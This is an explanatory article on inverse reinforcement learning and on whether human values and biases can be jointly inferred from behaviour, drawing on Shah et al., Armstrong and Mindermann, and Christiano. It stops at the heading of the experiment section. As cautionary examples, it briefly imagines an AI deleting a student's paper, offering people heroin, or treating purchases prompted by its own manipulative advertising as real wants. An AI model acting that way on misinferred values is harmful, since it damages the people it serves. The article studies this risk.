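# Can human values be learned from behaviour without assuming how people make decisions?

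## Why does inferring values from behaviour need a model of the human?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person or other agent wants from what they do. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their purchases in a similar way. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, IRL offers a way to give a system goals that nobody has managed to write down. The main difficulty is that an observer sees only a person's actions, which reflect their mistakes as well as their wants.

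*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Taken at face value, this behaviour suggests that the student prefers to lose sleep chasing a deadline and then miss it. The more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who knows about the fallacy would conclude that the student wanted to finish earlier. An observer who believed that students overestimate the time they need would conclude from the same behaviour that the student wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributed the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine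 an AI system that acts on this last conclusion by deleting the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Behaviour as the output of a planner

IRL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations a person can be in (for example, ten pages written and four days left), and its actions are what the person can do in them. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a numerical score to states or actions. A policy represents the person's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state.

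Two people can want the same thing and go about it differently, so something has to connect the reward function to the policy. Shah and colleagues call it the planner:

policy = planner(world, reward)

Here "world" means the states, the actions, the transition rule and the length of the task. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. For the student, the world includes how fast they actually write, the reward function favours submitting the paper on time, and the planner includes the habit of underestimating how long the work will take. Together they produce a policy of starting a month early and finishing late.

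IRL runs this equation backwards. Given the world and the observed policy (or a sample of actions from it), the learner looks for the reward function. To do this, it must assume some planner. Similarly, if a machine outputs 12, its input was 6 if it doubles numbers and 9 if it adds three. The assumed planner is the learner's human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model and treat it as a necessary part of any IRL algorithm.

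Researchers can also infer values from behaviour other than full demonstrations of a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that they can interpret many kinds of human response as choices based on a reward function, including comparing two options, pushing a robot away and switching it off. Interpreting each of these responses also requires a model of the human, since a person can switch off a robot by mistake.

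### Why not copy the person?

A system could skip the reward function and learn the policy directly by copying what people do in each situation. This is imitation learning, and it needs no theory of why people act as they do. But the learned policy can fail when the situation changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, describes a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely once experimenters disabled two of its legs. A robot with a reward function inferred in a form meant to carry over to new conditions learned a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in Google Maps. Engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend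 routes, improving overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The other reason is that a system might do better than the person it learned from. If it has inferred that the student wanted to submit on time, it can make a realistic schedule instead of copying the behaviour that made the student miss the deadline.

But inferred rewards are harder to check than copied behaviour, which can be compared with what the person does next. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, point out that methods that are good at predicting what we can observe may still be wrong about the hidden quantities behind it. A model that attributes the student's missed deadlines to the planning fallacy could forecast the student's next month as well as one that attributes them to a taste for missing deadlines. Either model would be fine for imitation, but a system that acts on the student's behalf also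 needs to be right about what the student wants.

### Optimality and Boltzmann rationality

The simplest human model is optimality: the person always takes the best available action. "Best" here takes the future into account. For each state s and action a, researchers define Q(s, a) as the total reward that the person can expect from taking a in s and then choosing perfectly ever after, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. In symbols,

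Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward function and γ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts. For the student at midnight, the Q of going to bed includes a night's sleep and also whatever the lost hours do to the deadline. An optimal person picks an action with the highest Q every time.

Early IRL work assumed that people act optimally, but counterexamples are easy to find. Under that assumption, even a chess master's blunder must have served the master's goals. Rawat and Rust note that programs now beat every human at chess, which is evidence against the idea that human players choose perfectly.

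The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. The person may take any action, but better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. Beta is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows towards infinity, the person's choices approach perfect ones.

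*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several arguments for the formula. One links it to Luce's choice axiom, a principle from psychology that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Another derives it by adding as little structure as possible to the observed behaviour, and a third assumes that working out the best option takes effort. The formula's convenience has probably also encouraged its use. Economists derive almost the same formula for people who choose perfectly but have passing reasons that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust explain that the formula is this neat only if those hidden reasons follow one particular probability distribution. The economists' version is awkward for IRL because the variation in someone's choices that a Boltzmann learner attributes to error may contain no errors at all.

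### What beta can and cannot settle

Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73 per cent of the time. With two options whose rewards are r(A) and r(B), the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B))))

and a probability of 0.73 means that beta times the difference in reward is about 1. If beta is 1, A is better than B by 1. If beta is 10, A is better by only 0.1. A fairly careless person with a clear preference and a very careful person with a slight one produce the same record, and more choices of the same kind will never tell them apart. The data fix the product and nothing else.

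Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many papers leave beta out of the formula, which implicitly sets it to 1. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and data is unlimited, a wrong beta only rescales the inferred reward function, without changing the ranking of policies.

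A wrong beta can do more harm when the learner sees only a handful of choices. If A is better by 1 and the person's beta is 1, the person will mistakenly pick B about one time in four. A learner that assumes a beta of 10 expects that mistake about once in 22,000 choices, so a single one will make it nearly rule out the true difference of 1. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulated navigation tasks that overestimating beta harmed the inferred rewards more than underestimating it did.

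They also propose measuring beta by first assigning the person a goal and seeing how often the person falls short of it. This separates beta from the difference in value that it multiplies. If A is known to be better than B by 1, and the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time, then beta is about 1. The learner can then use that value for choices where the person's goal is unknown. The method works to the extent that people are about as careful with an assigned goal as with their own.

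### Noise and systematic bias

In the Boltzmann model, the best action is the most likely one at any beta above zero, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so over enough observations the best action is chosen most often. A systematic bias leads people away from the best choice in a regular way, so its errors do not average out. If a student always underestimates how long papers will take, they will be late with paper after paper, and a Boltzmann learner will assign a higher probability each time to the student liking being late. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI models from people's judgements of their outputs, also notes that a fixed beta treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random noise. Lowering beta makes the learner's inferences more cautious but does not show the direction of the error.

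People can also be unsure of their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning what is rewarding. The Boltzmann formula describes a failure to act on the true reward function but doesn't cover learning, so the paper also assumes that the person's estimates approach the truth over time.

Five systematic biases come up repeatedly in research on this problem. Two of them involve hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for immediate rewards. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Shah and colleagues built all five biases into simulated demonstrators (a demonstrator is the real or simulated person whose behaviour the learner observes). They move around a grid with good and bad squares, and may slip sideways on any step.

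- Myopia: the demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, goes to a nearby reward and never notices a larger one farther off.
- Naive hyperbolic discounting: the demonstrator sets out for the large reward without foreseeing temptation, comes close to a small one on the way and stays there.
- Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting: the demonstrator foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to keep away from it.
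- Overconfidence: the demonstrator overrates the chance that a step will go as intended and takes a short path right beside the bad squares.
- Underconfidence: the demonstrator overrates the chance of slipping and makes a wide detour around bad squares that it would probably never have hit.

A learner that expects near-optimal choices would draw a different wrong conclusion from each pattern. It would infer that the naive demonstrator prefers the small reward to the large one. It would infer that the sophisticated demonstrator dislikes the small reward, because that demonstrator goes out of its way to avoid it. It would also infer that the overconfident demonstrator doesn't mind the bad squares very much.

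### Differences in reward that do not matter

Some uncertainty about the reward function is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. Potential shaping, which gives a person a payment on entering a place and takes it back when they leave, also leaves every comparison between policies the same, because the payments cancel out once the amounts allow for discounting. Rawat and Rust show that the relative odds of two actions depend on the gap between their Q values and not on the level of either, so choices reveal only differences in value.

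Skalse and Abate prove that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, and the learner has the right human model and unlimited data, all the remaining ambiguity is of this harmless sort. This holds only in the environment where the learner observed the person. For example, an action might lead to a beach or a forest with equal probability. A reward of 2 for the beach and 0 for the forest has the same average as 0 for the beach and 2 for the forest, so the person behaves identically under both. If the road to the forest then closes and the action always leads to the beach, the action is worth 2 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. This restriction is serious because much of the reason to infer rewards is to use them in new environments, and it applies even when the human model is perfect.

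### Learning the human model

Existing models of human decision-making are far from perfect. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah, said that people do not pursue their goals optimally, and that we cannot simply program in their failings because we do not know exactly what they are. Researchers have modelled particular failings, including myopia, hyperbolic discounting and sensitivity to risk. This helps if the person has the modelled bias, but otherwise the learner attributes the behaviour to the wrong mistake, as with the student who supposedly loves writing at night. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a complete model, since it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

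Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could learn its model of the human from data. In their proposal, the model is a planner, for instance a neural network that takes in a world and a reward function and outputs a policy. The system fits this planner and then uses it to infer the person's values, so any error in the planner carries over to the inferred values.

Learning a planner is much harder than learning a policy. A policy describes what a person does given their actual wants, while a planner must also describe what they would do with other wants, and the learner cannot observe wants. Shah and colleagues got mixed results, even with some assumptions about the demonstrator. They needed assumptions because, if the planner can be any function, even infinite data cannot determine the reward function.

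## Can behaviour alone reveal both the values and the mistakes?

A learner that doesn't know a person's planner must infer both the planner and the reward function from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone puts no restriction on the reward function. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations, which resolves many similar problems in science, does not help here.

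In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the learner is given the person's exact policy, π, so it can predict every action in every situation and would gain nothing by watching for longer. To keep the proofs short, they assume that the person always does the same thing in the same state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as this person does. The learner has to find the right pair among all the compatible ones.

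### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (the no-free-lunch theorem). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose a person at a lunch counter can take cake or salad, and always takes cake. A planner that outputs "cake" regardless of the rewards is compatible with loving cake, hating it, or not caring about food. The behaviour doesn't rule out this planner, even though it is silly to describe someone as having wants that don't influence what they do. More sensible planners create the same difficulty, because someone who prefers salad but has a weakness for sweet things would also take cake.

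This ambiguity is much worse than the kind that remains when the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that for a Boltzmann-rational person in a known world, behaviour leaves only potential shaping undetermined. With an unknown planner, two compatible reward functions can differ in any way. Watching the person in more environments can reveal wants they had no chance to act on before, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because for every reward function there will still be a planner that produces all the behaviour observed so far.

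Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly a system could do if it acted on its inferences. They measure this by regret, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy that the system follows, both according to the person's real reward function. They prove that for any policy the system might choose,

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have

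The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap between the best and worst policies. Everything the person has done is compatible with both R and −R. Switching from R to −R makes the best policy the worst and the worst policy the best, but the gap stays the same size. If the system's policy is in the lower half of the gap under R, the system loses at least half the gap when R is the person's real reward function. If the policy is in the upper half under R, it is in the lower half under −R, so the system loses at least half the gap when −R is the real one.

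At the lunch counter, suppose the dish the person wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A system that serves cake has a regret of 2 if the person wanted salad. A system that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish the person wants, which is half the maximum, and it doesn't need to observe the person. The bound concerns the worst case, and a system could do much better on average if it had good reason to think some pairs more probable than others. The person's behaviour can't provide that reason, because all compatible pairs predict it equally well.

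Armstrong and Mindermann call the theorem an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Here the person's reward function corresponds to "ought" and their behaviour to "is". The missing premise is a planner, which describes how the reward function influences behaviour. The parallel is loose, because Hume was writing about morality and people can want things that they ought not to have. But in both cases, adding more facts of the same kind does not make the conclusion follow. The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is any assumption that lets it choose between pairs of planner and reward function that predict the same behaviour.

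### What assumptions about the planner buy

Earlier researchers had inferred biases and preferences together, with decent results. Evans and colleagues did this for simulated diners who walked around a small town with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the learner in that study had only six planners to choose from. These modelled the diner as noisily rational, naive about temptation or sophisticated about it, and as either knowing or not knowing which restaurants were open. None of the planners was anti-rational. Even so, some of the conclusions were only that either the diner was naive or their choices were very noisy.

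Assuming less about how people make decisions limits what an observer can learn about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who assumes only that a person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero with experience. In general, the observer can then learn only which action the person prefers in each state. It could learn that the person prefers cake, but not whether they like salad almost as much or detest it. The paper provides guarantees about the whole reward function only under stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality.

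The analyst may also not know what a person believes. The cake eater may wrongly think that the salad contains nuts. Rawat and Rust treat behaviour as the combined result of rewards, beliefs and the discount factor. They warn that an analyst who wrongly assumes people's beliefs are accurate can fit their behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. If the rewards are known, the analyst can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. A tennis player presumably wants to win, so their choice of serve is evidence of what they believe about their chances.

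### Three pairs that are always simple

No-free-lunch theorems are common in machine learning but rarely matter in practice. Under most of them, no method can learn if every possible pattern is equally likely. In the real world, simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, so learners that favour simple explanations do well. A planner that outputs "cake" whatever the person wants seems like the kind of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should rule out.

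Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The program here has to specify both the planner and the reward function. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy and say nothing sensible about the person:

- The indifferent pair: every reward is zero, and the planner returns the person's policy regardless. The person wants nothing and acts anyway.
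- The greedy pair: the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy pair: this is the greedy pair with both parts negated. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person always does what they least want.

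A more human explanation of lunch than these is that the person values salad at 1 and cake at 0, but temptation adds 2 to the apparent value of anything sweet, so cake looks better by 2 to 1. The table shows how each pair explains the choice of cake.

| Pair | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Neither |
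| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Salad |
| Temptation-prone | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | Salad |
| Temptation-prone, negated | 0 | −1 | Reverses the rewards, adds 2 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | Cake |

The anti-greedy pair happens to imply the same preference about salad as the temptation-prone pair. But it also implies that the person would rather not drink water or look before crossing the road, since they do both.

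The degenerate pairs are short because each needs only the person's policy and a line or two of code. For example, the greedy pair's reward function runs the program for the policy and returns 1 if its output matches the action in question and 0 if it doesn't.

The formal argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which little code is needed for basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into one of the degenerate pairs, and inserting a minus sign. Let c be the most code that any of these operations adds to a program, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the person's policy, so the policy has a program of length at most K + c. Turning the policy into the indifferent or the greedy pair brings the length to at most K + 2c, and negating the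 greedy pair to get the anti-greedy pair brings it to at most K + 3c. If c is small, all three pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be.

A better psychological theory does not solve this problem. Suppose the person takes cake whenever it is in front of them but orders salad when choosing a day ahead. A love of salad plus a weakness for visible cake would compactly explain a long record of lunches. But the same explanation can be built into the greedy pair's reward function, which works out what a salad lover with that weakness would do and assigns a reward of 1 to doing it. Any theory that shortens the description of a person's behaviour shortens the descriptions of the degenerate pairs by the same amount.

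### The sign flip

The table's last row uses a method that works on any pair of planner and reward. For a planner p, −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds as p would, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the negated pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as the original pair (p, R). Describing the negated pair takes only two extra minus signs, so even if a learner found the pair that people would endorse, simplicity would hardly distinguish it from a pair with exactly the opposite values.

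Opposite wants can explain the same action even when nobody plans against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and judge from the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

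### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and negating a pair adds almost no complexity. Their conclusion that Occam's razor would mislead a learner also depends on a conjecture that the pair people would endorse is noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones.

Their reason is that the endorsed pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely how far each of the person's actions fell short of what they wanted. The earlier version of the paper measures this with a function that, in each state, subtracts the highest immediate reward available from the immediate reward of the person's action. The difference is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and always −1 for the anti-greedy pair. For a believable account of a human, it would vary with the situation,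 with a large shortfall when cake is in sight, none when ordering ahead, and similar variation for the person's other weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if describing these shortfalls takes enough extra code, even when the policy is already given, then the endorsed pair is more complex than all three degenerate pairs.

They argue for that "if" but don't prove it. People make a great many very detailed judgements about what is irrational, and these vary from culture to culture. For example, most of us would say that paying more for better chocolate reflects a preference, while paying more because we just saw a high number is a mistake. It seems unlikely that a short formula could recover all these judgements from behaviour.

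But the conjecture could still be false, because even a very complex explanation can be the simplest one available. If brains did contain a set of wants and a fallible procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by simulating both. The programs for the degenerate pairs would then have to include the endorsed pair plus a little extra code, so Occam's razor would favour the endorsed pair. Even a small difference in length might matter, because under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, and ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But this is a fragile basis for inferring someone's values, since changing the programming language can easily shift lengths by more than ten bits. The argument also requires a brain that divides neatly into a planner and a reward function,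 and there is no particular reason to expect evolution to have produced one.

NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it. One reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims with few facts behind them, as it contains no human data, and added that existing IRL methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. Another reviewer thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, and that the argument about simplicity was the important part. This reviewer objected that the paper had not justified its assumption about the complexity of the shortfalls, and that if the constant c is large, being within a few multiples of c of the simplest pair means very little. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found their explanation of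 the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

### Can a different kind of simplicity help?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the endorsed pair would have a very short description in some languages. One example is a language with a built-in command for "what this person really wants", but its designer would have had to build the answer into that command.

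One could count running time as well as length. This would penalise the greedy pair if its planner had to run the person's policy once for every available action to compare rewards. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward function's source code can detect that the code is just a wrapper around a policy, and run the policy only once. The indifferent pair avoids this problem because its planner ignores the rewards.

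Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

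Machine learning systems use regularisation, a family of techniques that penalise complicated models during training. They do not compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do in general. In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, though he took the proof as a sign that regularisation would also fall short.

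### Why not rule out the absurd answers?

In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to dismiss the anti-rational explanation, which implies that he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Ruling them all out would amount to writing down the right reward function by hand.

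The reader was not persuaded. He argued that a few natural constraints, checked against a large set of examples of what people do and don't do, would remove most of the harmful candidates, and that this might be good enough. Armstrong doubted that the constraints would look so simple once someone wrote them out. By then they agreed that IRL needs assumptions beyond the data but disagreed about how many, which the theorem does not settle. The sandwich example is evidence against the anti-rational explanation only for someone who already assumes that people generally don't want to be stabbed, an excellent assumption that does not come from the example itself.

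People seem to work out each other's wants, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. If the cake eater says "I shouldn't have had that", a friend will conclude that the salad was the better choice. Armstrong and Mindermann find this agreement trivial in everyday life but extraordinary given their theorem. They explain it by saying that most people sort behaviour into emotions, biases and rational choices in similar ways. The friend therefore relies on this shared way of sorting behaviour as well as on what the cake eater does. The remark is also behaviour, and it fits both a planner that makes people express regret out of politeness and one that makes them report their wants.

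Even if a learner could look inside a person's head, it would have to decide what each part of the brain represents, because the parts aren't labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money, but only if the variable called "cards" really represents the cards.

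Even a complete and correctly labelled program can fail to show what a machine values. Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, which sends it back to the first, and to shut off after many turns. One can say that the machine likes the first button and the switch coerces it, that it always liked the second button and the switch frees it, or that the switch changes what it likes. The same ambiguity arises when advertising influences people. If a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they then buy the product, the system might conclude that they wanted it all along.

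### Mistakes are not a prediction problem

Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, discusses why this doesn't bother them, using the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but the choice makes no practical difference because an engineer would get the same answers from both. The choice between two accounts of a person's wants can matter even when their predictions are identical, because a system that acts on one may do something completely different from a system that acts on the other.

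A reader's comment under the post gives an example. We might say that someone who drinks a lot of coffee would prefer to drink less and that the coffee is a lapse, which would lead a system to help them cut down. By similar reasoning, a system might offer people heroin because it infers that they want it and that not trying it is their mistake, since they would go on taking it if they started. Both accounts can fit everything that people do.

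Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the underlying point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), before Armstrong and Mindermann published their proofs. He asked readers to imagine having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this problem was wide open, with very little progress on the general case, and that it would still be very hard for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

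Christiano argues that if such a system only has to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is a better model. But a perfectly accurate model will only imitate the expert, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of the expert's mistakes, so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning cannot supply one, because it evaluates models only by how well they predict.

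Christiano thought the difficulty was more serious for some tasks than others. In a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, people behave nearly rationally and a crude error model is good enough. He did not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. He thought a better understanding of the brain, through cognitive science, might produce an answer but would more likely show that the question was badly defined. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

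### The same problem in economics

Economists face these two unknowns when they advise governments on whether to limit people's choices for their own good. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) gives the example of a minimum age for drawing a pension. A higher minimum protects people who would retire too early out of short-sightedness, but it hurts people who have good reasons to stop work, such as poor health. The right age depends on how many people are of each kind, but both kinds retire early if they can.

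Even perfectly rational choices reveal only part of what people prefer. When a fully informed, rational person picks one option from a menu, we learn that they like it at least as much as the others, but not how they rank the rest. Manski and Sheshinski consider the problem much more severe if people may also be irrational. They illustrate it with a result that Manski published in 1997. Suppose there are two medical treatments, each of which either works or fails for a given patient. A government knows how often each would work if everyone had to take it, and wants to know how well patients would do if they chose for themselves. Patients who always chose correctly would do well whenever at least one treatment works for them, while patients who always chose wrongly would do well only when both work.

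If each treatment works for half the population, one may work for exactly those patients whom the other fails. Free choice could then succeed for everyone or for no one. If the treatments work for 90 and 80 per cent, the success rate under free choice could be anywhere between 70 and 100 per cent. The government in this example knows more about outcomes than an IRL system usually would, since it has a direct measure of how good each option is. It still can't predict how well people would choose without knowing how their preferences and errors are related.

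Manski and Sheshinski complain that economists who study bounded rationality often write as if they could identify the best policy. They quote Bernheim and Taubinsky, who warned in a 2018 review of the field that many different models of how people choose can explain the same choices, and that economists find it extremely hard to agree on the right model even when they know what people would choose. Manski and Sheshinski recommend treating the uncertainty about preferences and errors as part of the policy problem, and looking for policies that are defensible without resolving it.

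## What happened when the human model was learned from data?

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner must assume something about the planner, but not necessarily a particular bias. Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions general enough to cover people who are short-sighted, overconfident or mistaken in ways nobody has thought of, and tried to learn the rest of the human model from data. They simulated the demonstrators, so they could check the inferred rewards against the real ones.

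### Assumptions in place of a particular bias

The first assumption is that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. Someone who is overconfident in one maze will be overconfident in the next, even if the rewards have moved. A learner with data from many mazes can look for one planner that explains the person's behaviour in all of them, which makes it harder to explain each maze with a different quirk.

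Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this assumption formally. A planner could be a long list of special cases, one for each maze, and it would still technically be the same planner everywhere. The researchers needed a planner that was simple as well as shared. In practice, they used one neural network for all the mazes and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They also added a small penalty for large weights (weights are the adjustable numbers in the network).

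Sharing a planner across mazes doesn't prevent the sign flip, because the negated planner can be shared too. Shah and colleagues therefore needed a further assumption. They tried assuming either that the demonstrator is close to optimal, or that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks and can use those tasks to see how the demonstrator goes wrong.

Although the aim is to learn what people want, experimenters can sometimes set up a task in which they already know. Filan gave the example of economists who pay people in lottery tickets. Having two tickets instead of one doubles the chance of winning, so two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability. The experimenter then knows how the person values different payments, at least until the person holds enough tickets to be sure of winning.

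### A planner that can be trained

To learn a planner, the researchers needed a program that could represent many ways of planning and that they could gradually adjust to match the demonstrator. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced one for finding routes through mazes. A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy when the rewards are known.

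Value iteration finds the Q of every action by repeated approximation. It first gives every square of the maze a value of zero, then repeats two steps. It calculates each action's Q from the current values of the squares where the action might lead, discounted by γ, then sets each square's value to the highest Q available there. Each round spreads a reward's influence one square further, and after enough rounds the values settle.

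Tamar and colleagues noticed that image-recognition networks already perform both steps. A convolution replaces each pixel of an image with a weighted sum of nearby pixels. If the pixels are squares of a maze and the weights are the discounted probabilities of moving to each neighbouring square, a convolution calculates the value of an action in every square at once. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers, so it can pick out the best action. A VIN alternates these two operations a fixed number of times.

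The weights don't have to be the correct probabilities, so a VIN can represent a biased planner. Suppose a step north succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to one side. An accurate planner would put a weight of 0.8 × γ on the square to the north. An overconfident planner might put 0.95 × γ there and almost nothing on the squares to either side. If all the weights are too small, distant rewards have little effect on the plan, which resembles short-sightedness. Training can find such weights from behaviour without anyone specifying the bias in advance.

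Shah told Filan that his VINs could come very close to the simulated biases but probably couldn't reproduce them exactly. At first they couldn't even represent optimal planning, which he discovered when a network kept training badly and he tried to work out the right weights by hand. Adding one more layer to the part of the network that processes rewards let them represent optimal planning, and the trained networks then worked much better.

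### Two ways to learn the planner

Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the mismatch between the network's output and the desired one, calculate how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the mismatch, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it. Here the output is a policy, and the mismatch is large when the network gives a low probability to the demonstrator's actions.

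A VIN takes the rewards as an input, so the same procedure can adjust the rewards instead of the weights. Shah and colleagues keep the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the planner outputs the observed behaviour. They compare this to a technique for studying image classifiers, in which researchers keep the classifier fixed and adjust an image until the classifier responds strongly to it.

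Their known-rewards method (Algorithm 1 in the paper) has two steps:

1. Take the tasks where the demonstrator's rewards are known, and adjust the planner's weights until it turns those rewards into the demonstrator's policies. The weights now contain the bias.
2. Freeze the weights. In each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the planner outputs the demonstrator's policy.

The near-optimal method (Algorithm 2) has no known rewards to start from:

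1. Generate random mazes and rewards, calculate the optimal policies, and train the planner to reproduce them. This step uses no data about the demonstrator.
2. Freeze the weights and infer a first set of rewards for the demonstrator's tasks, as if the demonstrator were optimal.
3. Unfreeze the weights and adjust the weights and the rewards together until they reproduce the demonstrator's policies.

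If an overconfident demonstrator walks right beside the bad squares, the near-optimal method would infer in its second step that those squares aren't very bad. In the third step, it can instead change the planner's weights so that it plans as if slips were less likely. This one change would help explain risky routes in thousands of mazes, whereas changing the rewards means adjusting each maze separately.

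The assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal affects only the starting point of the third step. How far the planner then moves from that point depends on details such as the length of training and the size of each adjustment. Filan asked why the researchers had not added a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner's weights. Shah said that starting from those weights was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work. He agreed that a penalty would probably be better because it would be easier to control.

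### The experiment

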